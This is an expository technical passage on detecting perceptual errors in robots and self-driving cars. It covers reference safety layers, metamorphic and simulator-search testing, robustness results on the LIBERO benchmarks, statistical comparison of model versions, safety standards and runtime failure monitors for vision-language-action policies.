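Critics object that simple reference systems raise too many false alarms. The proof by Bansal and colleagues does not address this, because it shows only that the algorithm detects certain obstacles, not that everything it reports is real. Their analysis leaves out the steps in Depth Clustering that reduce false detections. In one simulated drive past a vehicle in the next lane, the safety layer braked slightly more often than Apollo alone, with little effect on speed. But they do not report how many false alarms per hour to expect on real roads.

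Even a very low rate of false alarms could be a problem. A lidar that scans ten times a second makes 36,000 scans an hour. If one scan in 10,000 contains a false obstacle in the car's path and the network does not also report it, the car brakes needlessly 3.6 times an hour. At full braking, each false alarm lasting one scan slows the car by 0.75 metres per second. Waiting for a second scan would prevent most false alarms, but at 17 metres per second the car would travel another 1.7 metres before braking for a real obstacle.

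The simple system also cannot determine how the robot should respond to a particular object. A plastic bag and a rock of the same size can produce similar lidar points, but a car can safely drive over the bag. The argument that classes are unnecessary does not solve this problem, because it assumes that the car must avoid every obstacle. Ferreira and colleagues argue that in emergency braking, a car should stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow slightly for another moving vehicle, and that a laser signal alone does not distinguish the two. They consider a car that stops for everything too conservative to be useful.

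Supporters can reply that the simple system has only a narrow job. Perception Simplex adds obstacles the network has missed, but does not remove the network's ghost objects or correct its labels. It also withdraws its braking command as soon as Apollo detects the obstacle, even if the car then hits it. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that the car could avoid only by swerving into other vehicles. The simple system cannot compare those two dangers, so it leaves the decision to Apollo. This narrow role limits both the harm the simple system can do and the errors it can prevent. In the kitchen example, both systems would detect the object on the table, and the robot would still grip the glass too lightly.

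When the two systems disagree, the robot can choose what to do by comparing how bad the two possible mistakes would be, without establishing for certain which system is right. If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, stopping is the better choice whenever the chance of a real obstacle is above about 0.1 per cent. An unnecessary stop may delay a slow warehouse robot by only a few seconds. Ferreira and colleagues give an industrial robot as an example where it is straightforward to compare the braking distance with a laser measurement. On a motorway, stopping can cause a collision from behind, so the chance of a real obstacle has to be higher to justify it.

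A less drastic response is to slow down while collecting more evidence. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter. At a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared, a car needs 21 metres to stop from 17.7 metres per second, but only about 5 metres from half that speed. If the object turns out to be a bag, the car loses a few seconds. The car must still start slowing early enough to stop if the object is a rock.

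A third source can help decide which report is wrong, because two correct modules can outvote a faulty one. It can also distinguish cases that the first two cannot. Radar might help with the plastic bag, for example, because thin plastic reflects radio waves only weakly. But another sensor adds cost and its own false alarms, which is part of the dispute over removing radar from cars. The number of false alarms also depends on the voting rule. If each of three sensors independently reports a false obstacle in 1 scan in 1,000, braking on any report produces about 3 false alarms per 1,000 scans, while requiring two reports produces about 3 per million. But the stricter rule misses every real obstacle that only one sensor detects, such as the deer that only the radar had found.

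## Tests before deployment with altered scenes and baseline models

A reference system gives a second answer about the same scene. Before deployment, developers can also get a second answer by showing the same system an altered version of the scene. They don't need to know the correct answer, only that the alteration shouldn't change it. If a detector reports a pedestrian in a clear picture but not in the same picture with light rain added by a program, it is wrong about at least one of them.

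### Testing without the right answer

Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, and the rule that links the two answers a metamorphic relation. *DeepRoad* (2018), which applied the method to steering networks, illustrates it with the sine function. A tester who does not know the sine of 0.7 still knows that sin(−x) must equal −sin(x). A program that returns 0.64 for 0.7 and −0.61 for −0.7 therefore has a bug.

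For a perception network f, a picture x and an alteration T, the simplest relation is

d(f(T(x)), f(x)) ≤ δ

Here d measures the difference between the two outputs, and δ is the tolerance. For a classifier, d can be 0 if the labels match and 1 if they differ, with a tolerance of 0. In the kitchen example, x is the picture of the glass in low sun, and T could add a simulated blind that blocks the sun. If the network labels the first picture "plastic cup" and the second "glass", d is 1 and the test fails. A person must then check which label is wrong, but only for pairs whose labels differ.

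Like the consistency checks on recorded data, this test misses a wrong label that never changes. For example, a network passes if it wrongly outputs "plastic cup" both with and without the sun.

Some alterations to a scene supply part of the ground truth. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) tests systems that combine lidar scans from several vehicles. Its program inserts an object into the scans at a known position, so the test can reveal whether the detector misses it. The detector must also keep its other correct detections. In a second test, the program deletes an object, and if the detector still reports it, that detection is a ghost.

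Testers rarely require identical outputs, because bounding boxes shift slightly between runs and each shift would count as an error. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) classifies changes in confidence and position as minor, small, moderate or large, and counts only the last two as violations. It leaves the cut-offs to experts in the application.

### How the tolerance changes the count

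*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) tested three neural networks that steered a car from camera pictures. All three had placed in the top six of a competition run by the online school Udacity. The researchers brightened, blurred, shifted and rotated road pictures, and added fog and rain with Photoshop filters. The networks are small and old by current standards, so their error counts are only of historical interest, but anyone who runs such a test still has to choose how much the steering may change before it counts as an error.

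They used the relation

(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ × MSE

where θₜ is the network's steering angle for the altered picture, θ̂ is the human driver's angle for the original, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on unaltered pictures. The factor λ sets the tolerance. This relation does need a label for the original picture, but the tester does not have to label the altered copies.

The angles are scaled so that 1 stands for 25 degrees. One network, Chauffeur, had an MSE of 0.06. With a λ of 5, the squared difference may be up to 0.30, so the network can steer up to about 14 degrees away from the human driver's angle. If the driver went straight and the network turns 10 degrees in the fog, the test passes, but a turn of 15 degrees fails.

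At this setting, Tian and colleagues counted 6,339 errors across the three networks. Fog produced 4,448 of them, and a single network, Rambo, made 4,112 of the fog errors. The researchers checked the reported errors by hand and judged 130, about 2 per cent, to be harmless. But the count depends on λ. For simple alterations such as blur and brightness, it fell from 23,391 at a λ of 1 to 330 at 5 and 3 at 10. The count can help compare networks tested with the same settings, but it is not a failure rate.

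Retraining one of the networks with foggy and rainy pictures lowered its MSE from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. The training and test fog came from the same filter, so the experiment doesn't show how the network would do in real fog.

### Comparing a robot's movements

A vision-language-action model gives no labels to compare, but its movements can serve instead. Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots*, added an object away from the one that the robot had to handle, and required

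d_F(τ(P, E₁), τ(P, E₂)) ≤ δ

where P is the instruction, E₁ and E₂ are the scenes without and with the extra object, and τ is the gripper's path. The Fréchet distance d_F is the length of the shortest leash that would let two walkers follow the two paths from start to finish without turning back. The other relations replaced a verb with a synonym, changed the brightness, moved the target, or told the robot not to do the task. In the last two cases the path has to change.

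The researchers started from 1,864 simulated runs in which one of five models had completed its task, and altered each in five ways. In 4,295 of the 9,320 altered runs, the simulator's own check of the final state found that the task had failed. Their counts make it possible to work out how well the path comparison separates failed tasks from completed ones:

| Tolerance | Runs flagged | Share of failed tasks flagged | Share of completed tasks flagged |
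|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 7,182 | 85% | 70% |
| 0.2 m | 4,510 | 59% | 40% |
| 0.3 m | 2,300 | 33% | 18% |

The number of flagged runs is not very informative by itself, because Valle and colleagues largely fixed the share of violations in advance by setting the three tolerances at roughly the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis. The last two columns show that the comparison detects failed tasks poorly. Some of the flagged runs that completed the task were still faulty, since experts who reviewed a sample found collisions, unsteady movements and needless detours that the simulator's check ignores. In others, the robot may have taken a different but equally good path. The added object caused the most violations in most combinations of model and task at the tightest and loosest tolerances, but it stood only 10 centimetres from the target, so some of the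 detours may have been sensible.

### Searching a simulator for failing scenes

Suppose a developer wants to know when a detector misses a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van. The simulator can vary the height of the sun, the colour of the pedestrian's coat, the walking speed and the distance. Ten values for each give 10,000 scenes, which would take 83 hours at 30 seconds each. A search program instead runs 100 random scenes and keeps the ten in which the detector found the pedestrian latest. It changes one value in each, runs them again and repeats. After a few rounds, most of its scenes might have a low sun and a dark coat.

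*Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) combines such a search with metamorphic relations, because labelled underwater images are scarce and expensive. A genetic algorithm looks for the smallest set of alterations that changes a model's answer, and it found more failures than random search.

A search can favour alterations that activate parts of the network that earlier pictures did not, rather than those that bring it closer to failure. Tian and colleagues did this and raised the share of activated units in one network from 46 to 88 per cent. However, 46 of the 820 errors that the guided search reported were harmless, compared with 34 of the 4,448 reported in fog, probably because combining alterations can change the correct steering angle.

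Some of the failures a search finds would never occur with a real camera, because the search exploits any weakness it can reach, including the network's reaction to unrealistic graphics. A simulator can also miss real failures. If it does not model reflections in glass, it can't produce the glare from the kitchen example, however long the search runs. Tian and colleagues concede that the rain they add with filters may not match real rain, which depends on the position of the sun and the size of the drops. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), a survey, reports the objection that such filters cannot simulate complex weather at all. *DeepRoad* used a generative network to draw the weather instead. Its pictures may look more natural, but such a network could also alter the road in the image.

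Simulated failures are therefore hypotheses, which developers can test by rebuilding some of the scenes in the real world. For example, they could photograph a mannequin in a dark coat against a low sun and run the detector on the pictures. If the detector misses the mannequin in 15 of 20 rebuilt scenes, the simulator is a good guide to this kind of failure. If it misses only one, the simulator's graphics probably caused most of the simulated failures. Even realistic failures can't be used to estimate how often the detector will fail in use, because the search was designed to find hard cases.

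### Does the robot use its camera?

A robot can pass a test without seeing anything. For example, if a cup is always in the same place, the robot can pick it up with a memorised movement. Developers can check for this by running the same test with black images. If a robot completes 95 per cent of its tasks with normal images and 60 per cent with black ones, more than half the tasks do not need vision, and the test would not reveal perceptual errors in them.

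In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) blacked out the camera images given to several vision-language-action models. When they blacked out every camera, success fell to nearly zero. When they blacked out only the external camera and left the one on the robot's wrist, three models still completed 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3 per cent of their tasks.

The collapse shows that the models need images, but not that they use the right information in them. A black image is unfamiliar and could disrupt even a policy that only needs a rough view of the table. Swapped images are a stricter test because they look normal but show the wrong content. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) created similar images by swapping objects in the simulated scene. They told a model to put the salad dressing in a basket but replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, and the model picked up the soup. When they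 removed the bottle, the gripper closed on empty air where the bottle usually stood. A robot that does this in a kitchen has made a silent perceptual error, because it acts as if it had seen an object that is not there.

The instruction also had less influence than the models' name suggests. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the robot followed almost the same path when the instruction was a string of random letters. Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of the open model OpenVLA, did about as well on one group of tasks without an instruction as with one. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success dropped to nearly zero, and the model often carried out the original task instead.

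### The LIBERO studies before and after

Both studies build on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks. Zhou and colleagues explain that LIBERO tests models on the tasks they were trained on, with the objects moved too slightly to see. High scores may therefore reflect memorised movements. Fei and colleagues changed one aspect of the tasks at a time. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed by five of their ten models, including a version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera.

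| Model | Original | Camera position | Robot's starting pose | Instruction | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
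| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

The last four models originally score within three points of each other, but with a moved camera their scores range from 4.3 to 59.7. Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, which is debatable. Some move the camera to twice its original distance or swing it up to 75 degrees around the scene. A camera bolted to a factory wall would not move that much. Other changes turn the camera by only 2 to 10 degrees, as a knock might.

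*LIBERO-PRO* reports an even sharper drop. OpenVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5 all scored above 90 per cent on the original tasks. When Zhou and colleagues moved the objects in one group of tasks, success fell to 38 per cent for π0.5 and to zero for the other two. π0 kept 70.4 per cent under layout changes in *LIBERO-Plus*, but those changes include added objects, which π0 mostly ignored. The result also depends on how far the target moves. In a separate test, π0's success fell to zero once the object had moved more than 0.2 units, and π0.5's after about 0.4 units.

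Newer models lose much less when tasks are altered. In 2025, OpenVLA-OFT scored 69.6 per cent on *LIBERO-Plus*, the altered version of LIBERO. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 96.75 per cent on LIBERO and 80.03 per cent on *LIBERO-Plus* for ABot-M0, without extra training for the altered tasks. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2 and 87.8 per cent on the same two benchmarks for its own model, but says that its method does not by itself solve viewpoint changes or large rearrangements.

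Varied training data also helps, but more with some changes than with others. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional demonstrations with altered scenes. The success rate rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent with a moved camera, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent with a different starting pose.

### Which part of the agent failed?

A robot may fail a LIBERO task because of a perceptual error or a clumsy movement, and the success rate does not distinguish the two. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CanTest, which assigns each failure to perception, memory, planning or decision. They tested three agents that follow written instructions through simulated homes and other interiors.

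CanTest builds its test cases in a loop:

1. A language model writes an instruction from the scene's list of rooms and objects, such as taking a towel from the bathroom to the table in the bedroom.
2. The agent carries out the instruction. The case gets a score of zero if the agent succeeds, and a higher score if it fails, depending partly on the size of the error that caused the failure.
3. The program picks high-scoring cases more often and alters them. Those near the top usually get a new target object in the same room, and weaker ones usually get a different room.

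To find the cause of a failure, CanTest compares the agent's outputs at each step with expected ones. An image-tagging network supplies the expected objects, a record of earlier views supplies the expected memory, and a navigation program with the full map supplies the expected route. The decision should match the planned action. When an output differs from the expected one, CanTest replaces it and lets the agent continue from there. If the agent then succeeds, that error was decisive. If several errors are decisive, CanTest identifies the earliest as the cause.

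Suppose an agent is looking for a green door. At step 12 it mistakes the door for a wardrobe, and at step 20 it plans a route down the wrong corridor. If correcting either error would make the run succeed, CanTest attributes the failure to perception.

Chen and colleagues measure accuracy by how often replacing the faulty outputs with the expected ones turns a failure into a success. This repair rate was 84 to 86 per cent for perception, 81 to 84 per cent for memory, 86 to 90 per cent for planning and 95 to 97 per cent for decision. The expected outputs therefore usually rescue the agent, but this doesn't establish that CanTest found the right source of the failure. The route planner knows the whole map, so its route can rescue an agent that planned sensibly but had misread the scene. A more direct test would insert a known error, such as one swapped label, and count how often CanTest attributes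 the failure to perception.

Perception accounted for 26 to 31 per cent of the failures in the three agents. That share does not apply to normal use, because the search gives extra weight to capabilities for which it has found few failures. The image-tagging network can also make the same mistake as the agent, and CanTest then does not detect the perceptual error. For a physical robot, nobody has the full map and the expected outputs, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not transfer directly.

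### Comparing a new version with the old one

Developers often update perception models and usually compare versions by accuracy. Suppose the old version labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and the new one 910. The gain of one percentage point may come from fixing 40 errors and introducing 30 new ones. If the planner or the staff had adapted to the old version's weaknesses, the new errors could be more dangerous than the ones the update fixed.

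McNemar's test shows whether such a gain could be due to chance. It ignores the 930 images on which both versions were right or both were wrong. With b images newly right and c newly wrong, it computes

(b − c)² / (b + c)

For this update, the result is 10² / 70, or about 1.4. The threshold at the usual 5 per cent level is 3.84, so the test does not show that the new version is better in general. With 70 changed images, a split of 44 to 26 would exceed that threshold.

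The test treats every error as equally important, so whatever the average result, the developer should also look at the 30 newly wrong images to see how serious the mistakes are.

*Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compared new robot policies with baselines built on the same two underlying models, Ovis-U1 and Wan, using 1,506 tasks from *LIBERO-Plus*. With Ovis-U1 and a moved camera, the new policy completed 71 tasks that the baseline failed, and the baseline completed 9 that the new policy failed. This is a clear improvement, with a McNemar's statistic of 48. With Wan, the new policy completed 31 tasks that the baseline failed but failed 28 that the baseline completed, so the overall score barely changed and the statistic was only 0.15.

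Each policy attempted each task only once. A robot policy can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so some of the 28 losses may be random. Running the baseline twice would show how many results change when the software stays the same. If about 25 tasks go from success to failure between two baseline runs, the 28 losses are little evidence that the new version is worse.

### What a clean test proves

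Suppose the updated robot then completes 3,000 trials without a perceptual error. If its true error rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5 per cent when p is about 0.001. The developer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. For n trials without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n. A single error in the 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 1 in 630.

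A limit of 1 in 1,000 may still be too high, because a warehouse robot that handles 1,000 objects a day could average one error a day and still be consistent with the test results.

The calculation also requires independent trials, so 3,000 consecutive video frames would not count as 3,000 trials. If the developer corrects the software after an error and repeats the same trials, a result with no errors no longer supports the limit, because the software has been adjusted to pass those trials.

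The limit holds only for the mixture of conditions in the test. If 30 of the 3,000 trials took place in fog and none produced an error, the error rate in fog could still be as high as 9.5 per cent, because only those 30 trials measure it. A robot sent to a foggy harbour would need its own test. Corruption benchmarks can help testers choose which conditions to include, but they don't measure how often a particular robot will meet them.

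The same formula gives an upper limit on the success rate when every trial fails. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) describes the *LIBERO-PRO* protocol as 20 runs of each of ten tasks for every kind of change. If all 200 runs failed and were independent, the formula would put the true success rate below about 1.5 per cent. But runs of the same task resemble each other, so the result is weaker evidence about tasks outside the set.

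### What the safety standards ask

ISO 21448 covers road vehicle hazards that arise even though no part has broken, including those caused by perceptual errors. Developers following the standard identify the conditions that trigger such errors, test the system in those conditions, and search for hazardous situations they have not thought of. They must then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Metamorphic tests and simulator searches are suited to finding unknown situations, and repeated trials help estimate the risk in known ones.

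Under ISO/PAS 8800, which deals specifically with AI in road vehicles, developers must derive safety requirements for the AI component, show that the training and test data suit the intended conditions, and check the component against those requirements. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. For perception, the case must address what the system can detect, how it can fail, and how well the tests cover its operating conditions.

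None of the three sets a general limit on the rate of perceptual errors. A developer who presents 3,000 error-free trials must therefore justify both the target error rate of 1 in 1,000 and the choice of trials.

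## Trials of monitors on acting robots

An error rate such as 1 in 1,000 counts all perceptual errors equally, but on a working robot some errors change nothing and others ruin the task. The robot works in a closed loop, so it may correct a mistake once it has a better view, or it may act on the mistake and make more. *FRAMES* (Periasami, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes how mistakes compound when a humanoid robot carries a box. If the robot stops in the wrong place, it can't grip the box cleanly. If it starts walking too early, the box may still be on the table. Unless something detects this, the robot plans its next steps as if it were holding the box.

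### A harmless large error and a costly small one

Suppose the household robot is about to pick up a glass 7 centimetres wide with a gripper that opens to 9 centimetres, leaving 1 centimetre on each side. Its detector misplaces a chair at the far end of the kitchen by 80 centimetres and places the glass 1.5 centimetres too far to the left. A benchmark would count the chair as both a missed object and a ghost. It would count the glass as correct, because the predicted and true boxes have an overlap of 0.65, above the usual threshold of 0.5. But the arm never goes near the chair, while one gripper finger comes down on the rim of the glass and knocks it over.

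An engineer can weight errors by their effect on the plan. If s is the true scene, ŝ is the scene that the perception system reports, and C(p, s) is the cost of carrying out plan p in the true scene, the weight of an error is

C(plan(ŝ), s) − C(plan(s), s)

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each second of work and 100 points for breaking a glass, and picking up the glass takes 10 seconds. If its description puts the chair in the wrong place, the robot makes the same plan as it would with a perfect description, so the error's weight is 10 − 10 = 0. If the description puts the glass in the wrong place, the robot breaks it, and the weight is 110 − 10 = 100. These weights hold only for this task. If the robot next has to drive past the chair, the 80-centimetre error in the chair's position could cause a collision.

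The formula needs the true scene, so it works in a simulator or a labelled test but not on a working robot. A working robot's planner can still compare the plans for each plausible label, such as those in a conformal prediction set. If all the labels lead to the same plan, the robot can go ahead without determining which label is correct. If they require different grips, it should look again. Like the prediction set, this comparison doesn't help when the detector gives the wrong label a confidence of 0.97.

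A vision-language-action model doesn't output a scene description that could be checked for errors, so researchers usually judge its monitors by whether they predict that a whole run will fail. This measure misses perceptual errors that don't cause failure, and it also counts failures caused by clumsy movement.

### Where the monitors get their signal

SAFE (Gu and colleagues, 2025) trains a small classifier on the policy's internal activations from successful and failed runs to predict whether the current run will fail. Developers label only the outcome of each run, and SAFE applies that label to every step. Park, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* that this mislabels many good steps. If a robot grasps a carrot correctly but fails to place it in the bowl, the steps of the grasp are also labeled as failure.

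FAIL-Detect, published by Xu and colleagues in 2025, learns only from successful runs, so developers don't need to collect failures. It measures how unusual the current observation or planned action is compared with the successful runs. Like other detectors of unfamiliar input, it can miss an error that looks ordinary.

An older monitor, Sentinel, presented by Agia and colleagues in 2024, combines two checks. Many policies plan a short sequence of movements and replan before finishing it, so successive plans overlap. Sentinel's action check samples several plans each time and measures how much the overlapping parts differ. The other check uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is making progress. The action check can detect a policy that switches back and forth between two objects. If the policy consistently plans for the wrong object, only the vision-language model could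 detect the mistake.

In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) re-ran these methods on 600 simulated runs of π0.5 in six manipulation tasks. Half of the runs were failures. Two versions of SAFE separated failed from successful runs with AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.93, and two versions of FAIL-Detect reached 0.88 and 0.90. Sentinel's action check, tested without the vision-language model, scored 0.48, no better than chance. On tasks left out of the monitors' training, SAFE still reached 0.86 to 0.90, but FAIL-Detect dropped to 0.63 to 0.67. A developer who trains FAIL-Detect only on successful runs may therefore have to collect new ones for every new task.

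### Monitors from 2026

Hide-and-Seek, the monitor by Park and colleagues, also uses one label per run, but training finds the steps that went wrong. A small network with memory reads the policy's internal features for each action and outputs a score. Training requires the highest score in a failed run to exceed the highest score in a successful run by a set margin. Within a failed run, it also locates the sharpest rise in the score and requires the average after that point to be higher than the average before it.

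Bhardwaj and colleagues propose Progress Probes, a method that needs data only from successful runs. A probe, here a weighted sum of the policy's activations, estimates how much of the task remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. The monitor compares this estimate with the average successful run. If that run lasts 20 seconds, half the task should remain after 10 seconds, so a robot with an estimate of 0.8 at that point is behind by 0.3. The alarm sounds only when the robot is behind by more than a threshold.

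ReAP, by Liu and colleagues, computes a risk score from DINOv2 features of the camera images, without using the policy's activations. It then predicts the features that would follow the proposed movements and scores those too. It raises an alarm if either score is too high.

### How many failures do they catch?

A monitor that scores every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each step has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the monitor will interrupt 26 per cent of successful runs that last 300 steps. Park and colleagues and Liu and colleagues therefore both use conformal thresholds, which limit the share of successful runs that trigger an alarm. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The table compares their results on LIBERO-10,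 ten long simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark.

| Monitor | OpenVLA, Park and colleagues | OpenVLA, Liu and colleagues | π0, Park and colleagues | π0, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, adding up step scores | 82.3% | 68.7% | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| SAFE, network with memory | 67.0% | 52.8% | 77.4% | 87.1% |
| Hide-and-Seek | 85.2% | – | 88.5% | – |
| ReAP | – | 77.0% | – | 86.5% |

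The figures from Park and colleagues are for tasks the monitor had seen in training. With OpenVLA, the first version of SAFE scored nearly 14 points higher in one paper than in the other, which is more than either new monitor's lead over it. The two papers used different recorded runs and different limits on false alarms, so the table can't show whether Hide-and-Seek is better than ReAP.

The limits on false alarms were also loose. Park and colleagues average their results over settings that allow false alarms in 15, 20 and 25 per cent of successful runs. A kitchen robot that interrupted one successful run in five would soon annoy its owner, even if the monitor caught most failures.

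On a real arm running π0.5, Hide-and-Seek reached a balanced accuracy of 97 per cent on two groups of familiar tasks, one with cubes and one with kitchen objects. On tasks left out of training, it scored 91 per cent with the cubes and 97 per cent with the kitchen objects. The first version of SAFE scored 99 per cent on the familiar cube tasks but 80 per cent on the unfamiliar ones. Hide-and-Seek's lead on the unfamiliar cube tasks is more useful to a developer, because a household robot constantly meets new combinations of objects.

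Bhardwaj and colleagues tested Progress Probes on 120 runs of a real robot arm, 20 for each of six tasks, with equal numbers of successes and failures. They measured how well its score separated moments before a failure from moments after it, and report an average AUROC of 0.78, the best of all the methods. But the values they list for the six tasks average 0.72, while those for a version of FAIL-Detect average 0.76, not the reported 0.69. So the ranking depends on how they averaged. On tasks left out of training, the listed values match the reported averages, and Progress Probes leads 0.81 to 0.69.

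Its worst result was an AUROC of 0.26, for pouring coffee beans into a bowl without spilling any. This means the score was usually higher before a spill than after it. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a few spilled beans cover so little of the image that the policy's activations barely change. This resembles a silent perceptual error, in which the evidence is also too small or too faint to affect the network's output. But the AUROC for this task was 0.84 in the test with tasks left out of training, so the low figure may be unreliable.

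### When the alarm comes

Measuring lead time requires knowing when it becomes too late to act, and none of these trials measured that directly. Park and colleagues came closest by having GPT-5.2 mark on video when each failure began and comparing that time with the first alarm. On average, Hide-and-Seek raised the alarm before the marked start of the failure by 2 to 8 per cent of the run's length, or 0.6 to 2.3 seconds in a 30-second run. With OpenVLA on unfamiliar tasks, the first version of SAFE raised it after the marked start by 27 per cent of the run's length, or about eight seconds in a 30-second run.

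These averages exclude failures that a monitor missed. They may also include many late alarms offset by early ones. For π0 on unfamiliar tasks, the average lead of 5 per cent varied by about 9 percentage points across three repetitions.

The other papers time the alarm from the start of the run. ReAP's first alarm came, on average, 33 per cent of the way through failed runs of OpenVLA and 40 per cent of the way through those of π0, with a missed failure counted as an alarm at the end. Without the network that predicts the result of a movement, the alarm came later, at 45 and 47 per cent.

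However, an early alarm may not mean that the monitor has detected an error. If alarms are timed from the start of the run, the best possible alarm comes at the first step, before the robot has done anything wrong. A monitor could get some credit for early alarms just by recognising a task that the policy often fails.

Progress Probes is slower by design. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it caught 19 per cent of the simulated failures by halfway through the run, 54 per cent by three quarters and 64 per cent by the end. If a robot gets stuck during a 20-second task, the fraction of the task expected to remain falls by 0.05 per second, while the estimated fraction stays the same. If the alarm sounds when the two differ by 0.15, a threshold chosen here for illustration, it sounds three seconds after the robot gets stuck. That is soon enough if the robot is pushing against a drawer, but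 too late if it has let go of a glass.

Most of these results come from scoring finished runs, so the alarms could not affect the outcome. In one simulated experiment, Park and colleagues let the monitor influence the robot. π0 proposed several movements at each decision, and the robot carried out the one to which the monitor gave the lowest failure score. The success rate rose from 83.4 to 87.4 per cent. The score can therefore help to choose between movements, but if the robot has mistaken the object, all the proposed movements may be ways of picking up the wrong one.

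### A vision-language model as the monitor

A vision-language model can check a task without access to the policy's activations. In the *FRAMES* trials, Periasami and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to monitor a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation. Before each skill, such as grasping a box, a planner describes what success and failure would look like. About once a second, the monitor receives three camera views from the start of the skill and the same three views from the current moment, along with a summary of how objects and contacts have changed. It then classifies the skill as in progress, succeeded or failed.

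The researchers ran 100 trials, ten failures and ten successes for each of five tasks:

| Task | Failures caught | Successes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp and lift a box | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Keep hold of the box | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Approach without touching the box | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Lift the red box, not the blue one | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Put the box on the blue pad, not the yellow one | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
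| Total | 48 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

In the two failures it missed, the monitor reported that the task was still in progress after the robot had finished. In three of the four false alarms, the robot's hands looked close to the box, so the monitor reported a collision that had not happened. In the fourth, the robot had released the box but still appeared to be holding it.

These are good results for a general-purpose model, but half of the trials were failures. If only 5 per cent of 1,000 runs failed, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give 48 correct alarms and 76 false ones. The summary of contacts and movements also came from the simulator's exact data, whereas a physical robot would have to estimate them with sensors that can be wrong.

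Periasami and colleagues do not report how long after a failure the alarm came. A box that slips from a height of 1 metre reaches the floor in 0.45 seconds, so a monitor that checks once a second can usually detect the fall only after the box has landed. The alarm still stops the robot from walking off without the box.

Other comparisons were less favourable to vision-language models. When Park and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B check LIBERO-10 runs of OpenVLA, it reached a balanced accuracy of 71 per cent and took 2.3 seconds per step. Hide-and-Seek reached 84 per cent and took a thousandth of a second per step. The comparison was somewhat unfair because a single frame judged a failure was enough to mark the whole run as failed, and long runs contain many frames.

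Bhardwaj and colleagues tested Robometer, a vision-language model trained on robot videos to estimate progress. Its AUROC for detecting failed runs was 0.78 without further training and 0.92 after training on successes and failures from the test tasks. Developers therefore need to collect failures first to get the better result, as they do for SAFE.

### Seeing the target and reaching it

A monitor for perceptual errors can prevent only the failures that such errors cause. *HumanCLAW* (Siyao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often vision-language models fail for other reasons when they control a body. Nine models steered a simulated human figure through 41 furnished houses. Every half second, the model received the view from the figure's head and a written history, then chose a skill such as walking, turning or sitting. Separate software carried out the movement and kept the figure balanced,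 so poor motor control could not cause the failures.

The agent had to find an object, stop within 20 centimetres of it and, if the object was a bed, couch or toilet, sit on it. The best model, Gemini-3.1, completed all three stages in 16.8 per cent of the episodes that included sitting. A program used fixed rules to assign each failure to one cause. The percentages in each column cover only failures at that stage.

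| Cause | Finding (5,489 failures) | Reaching (3,706 failures) | Sitting (513 failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not report a visible target, or reported one that was out of view | 23% | 9% | – |
| Stopped too far away | – | 30% | – |
| Did not notice that the body had arrived, was stuck or was in the wrong place | 9% | 34% | 81% |
| Searched or planned badly | 51% | 17% | 19% |
| Moved without getting anywhere | 12% | 10% | – |
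| Target too far from the start | 6% | – | – |

Siyao and colleagues conclude that recognition is not the bottleneck and that the models lack awareness of their own bodies. In 58 per cent of the sitting failures, for example, the figure sat down where there was no seat. The best models' results support the conclusion about recognition. The target appeared in Gemini-3.1's view in 69.9 per cent of episodes, and the model reported it in 64.9 per cent. But Claude-4.8 had the target in view in 55.7 per cent of episodes and reported it in 32.6 per cent, so it failed to report the target in about four of every ten episodes in which it was visible.

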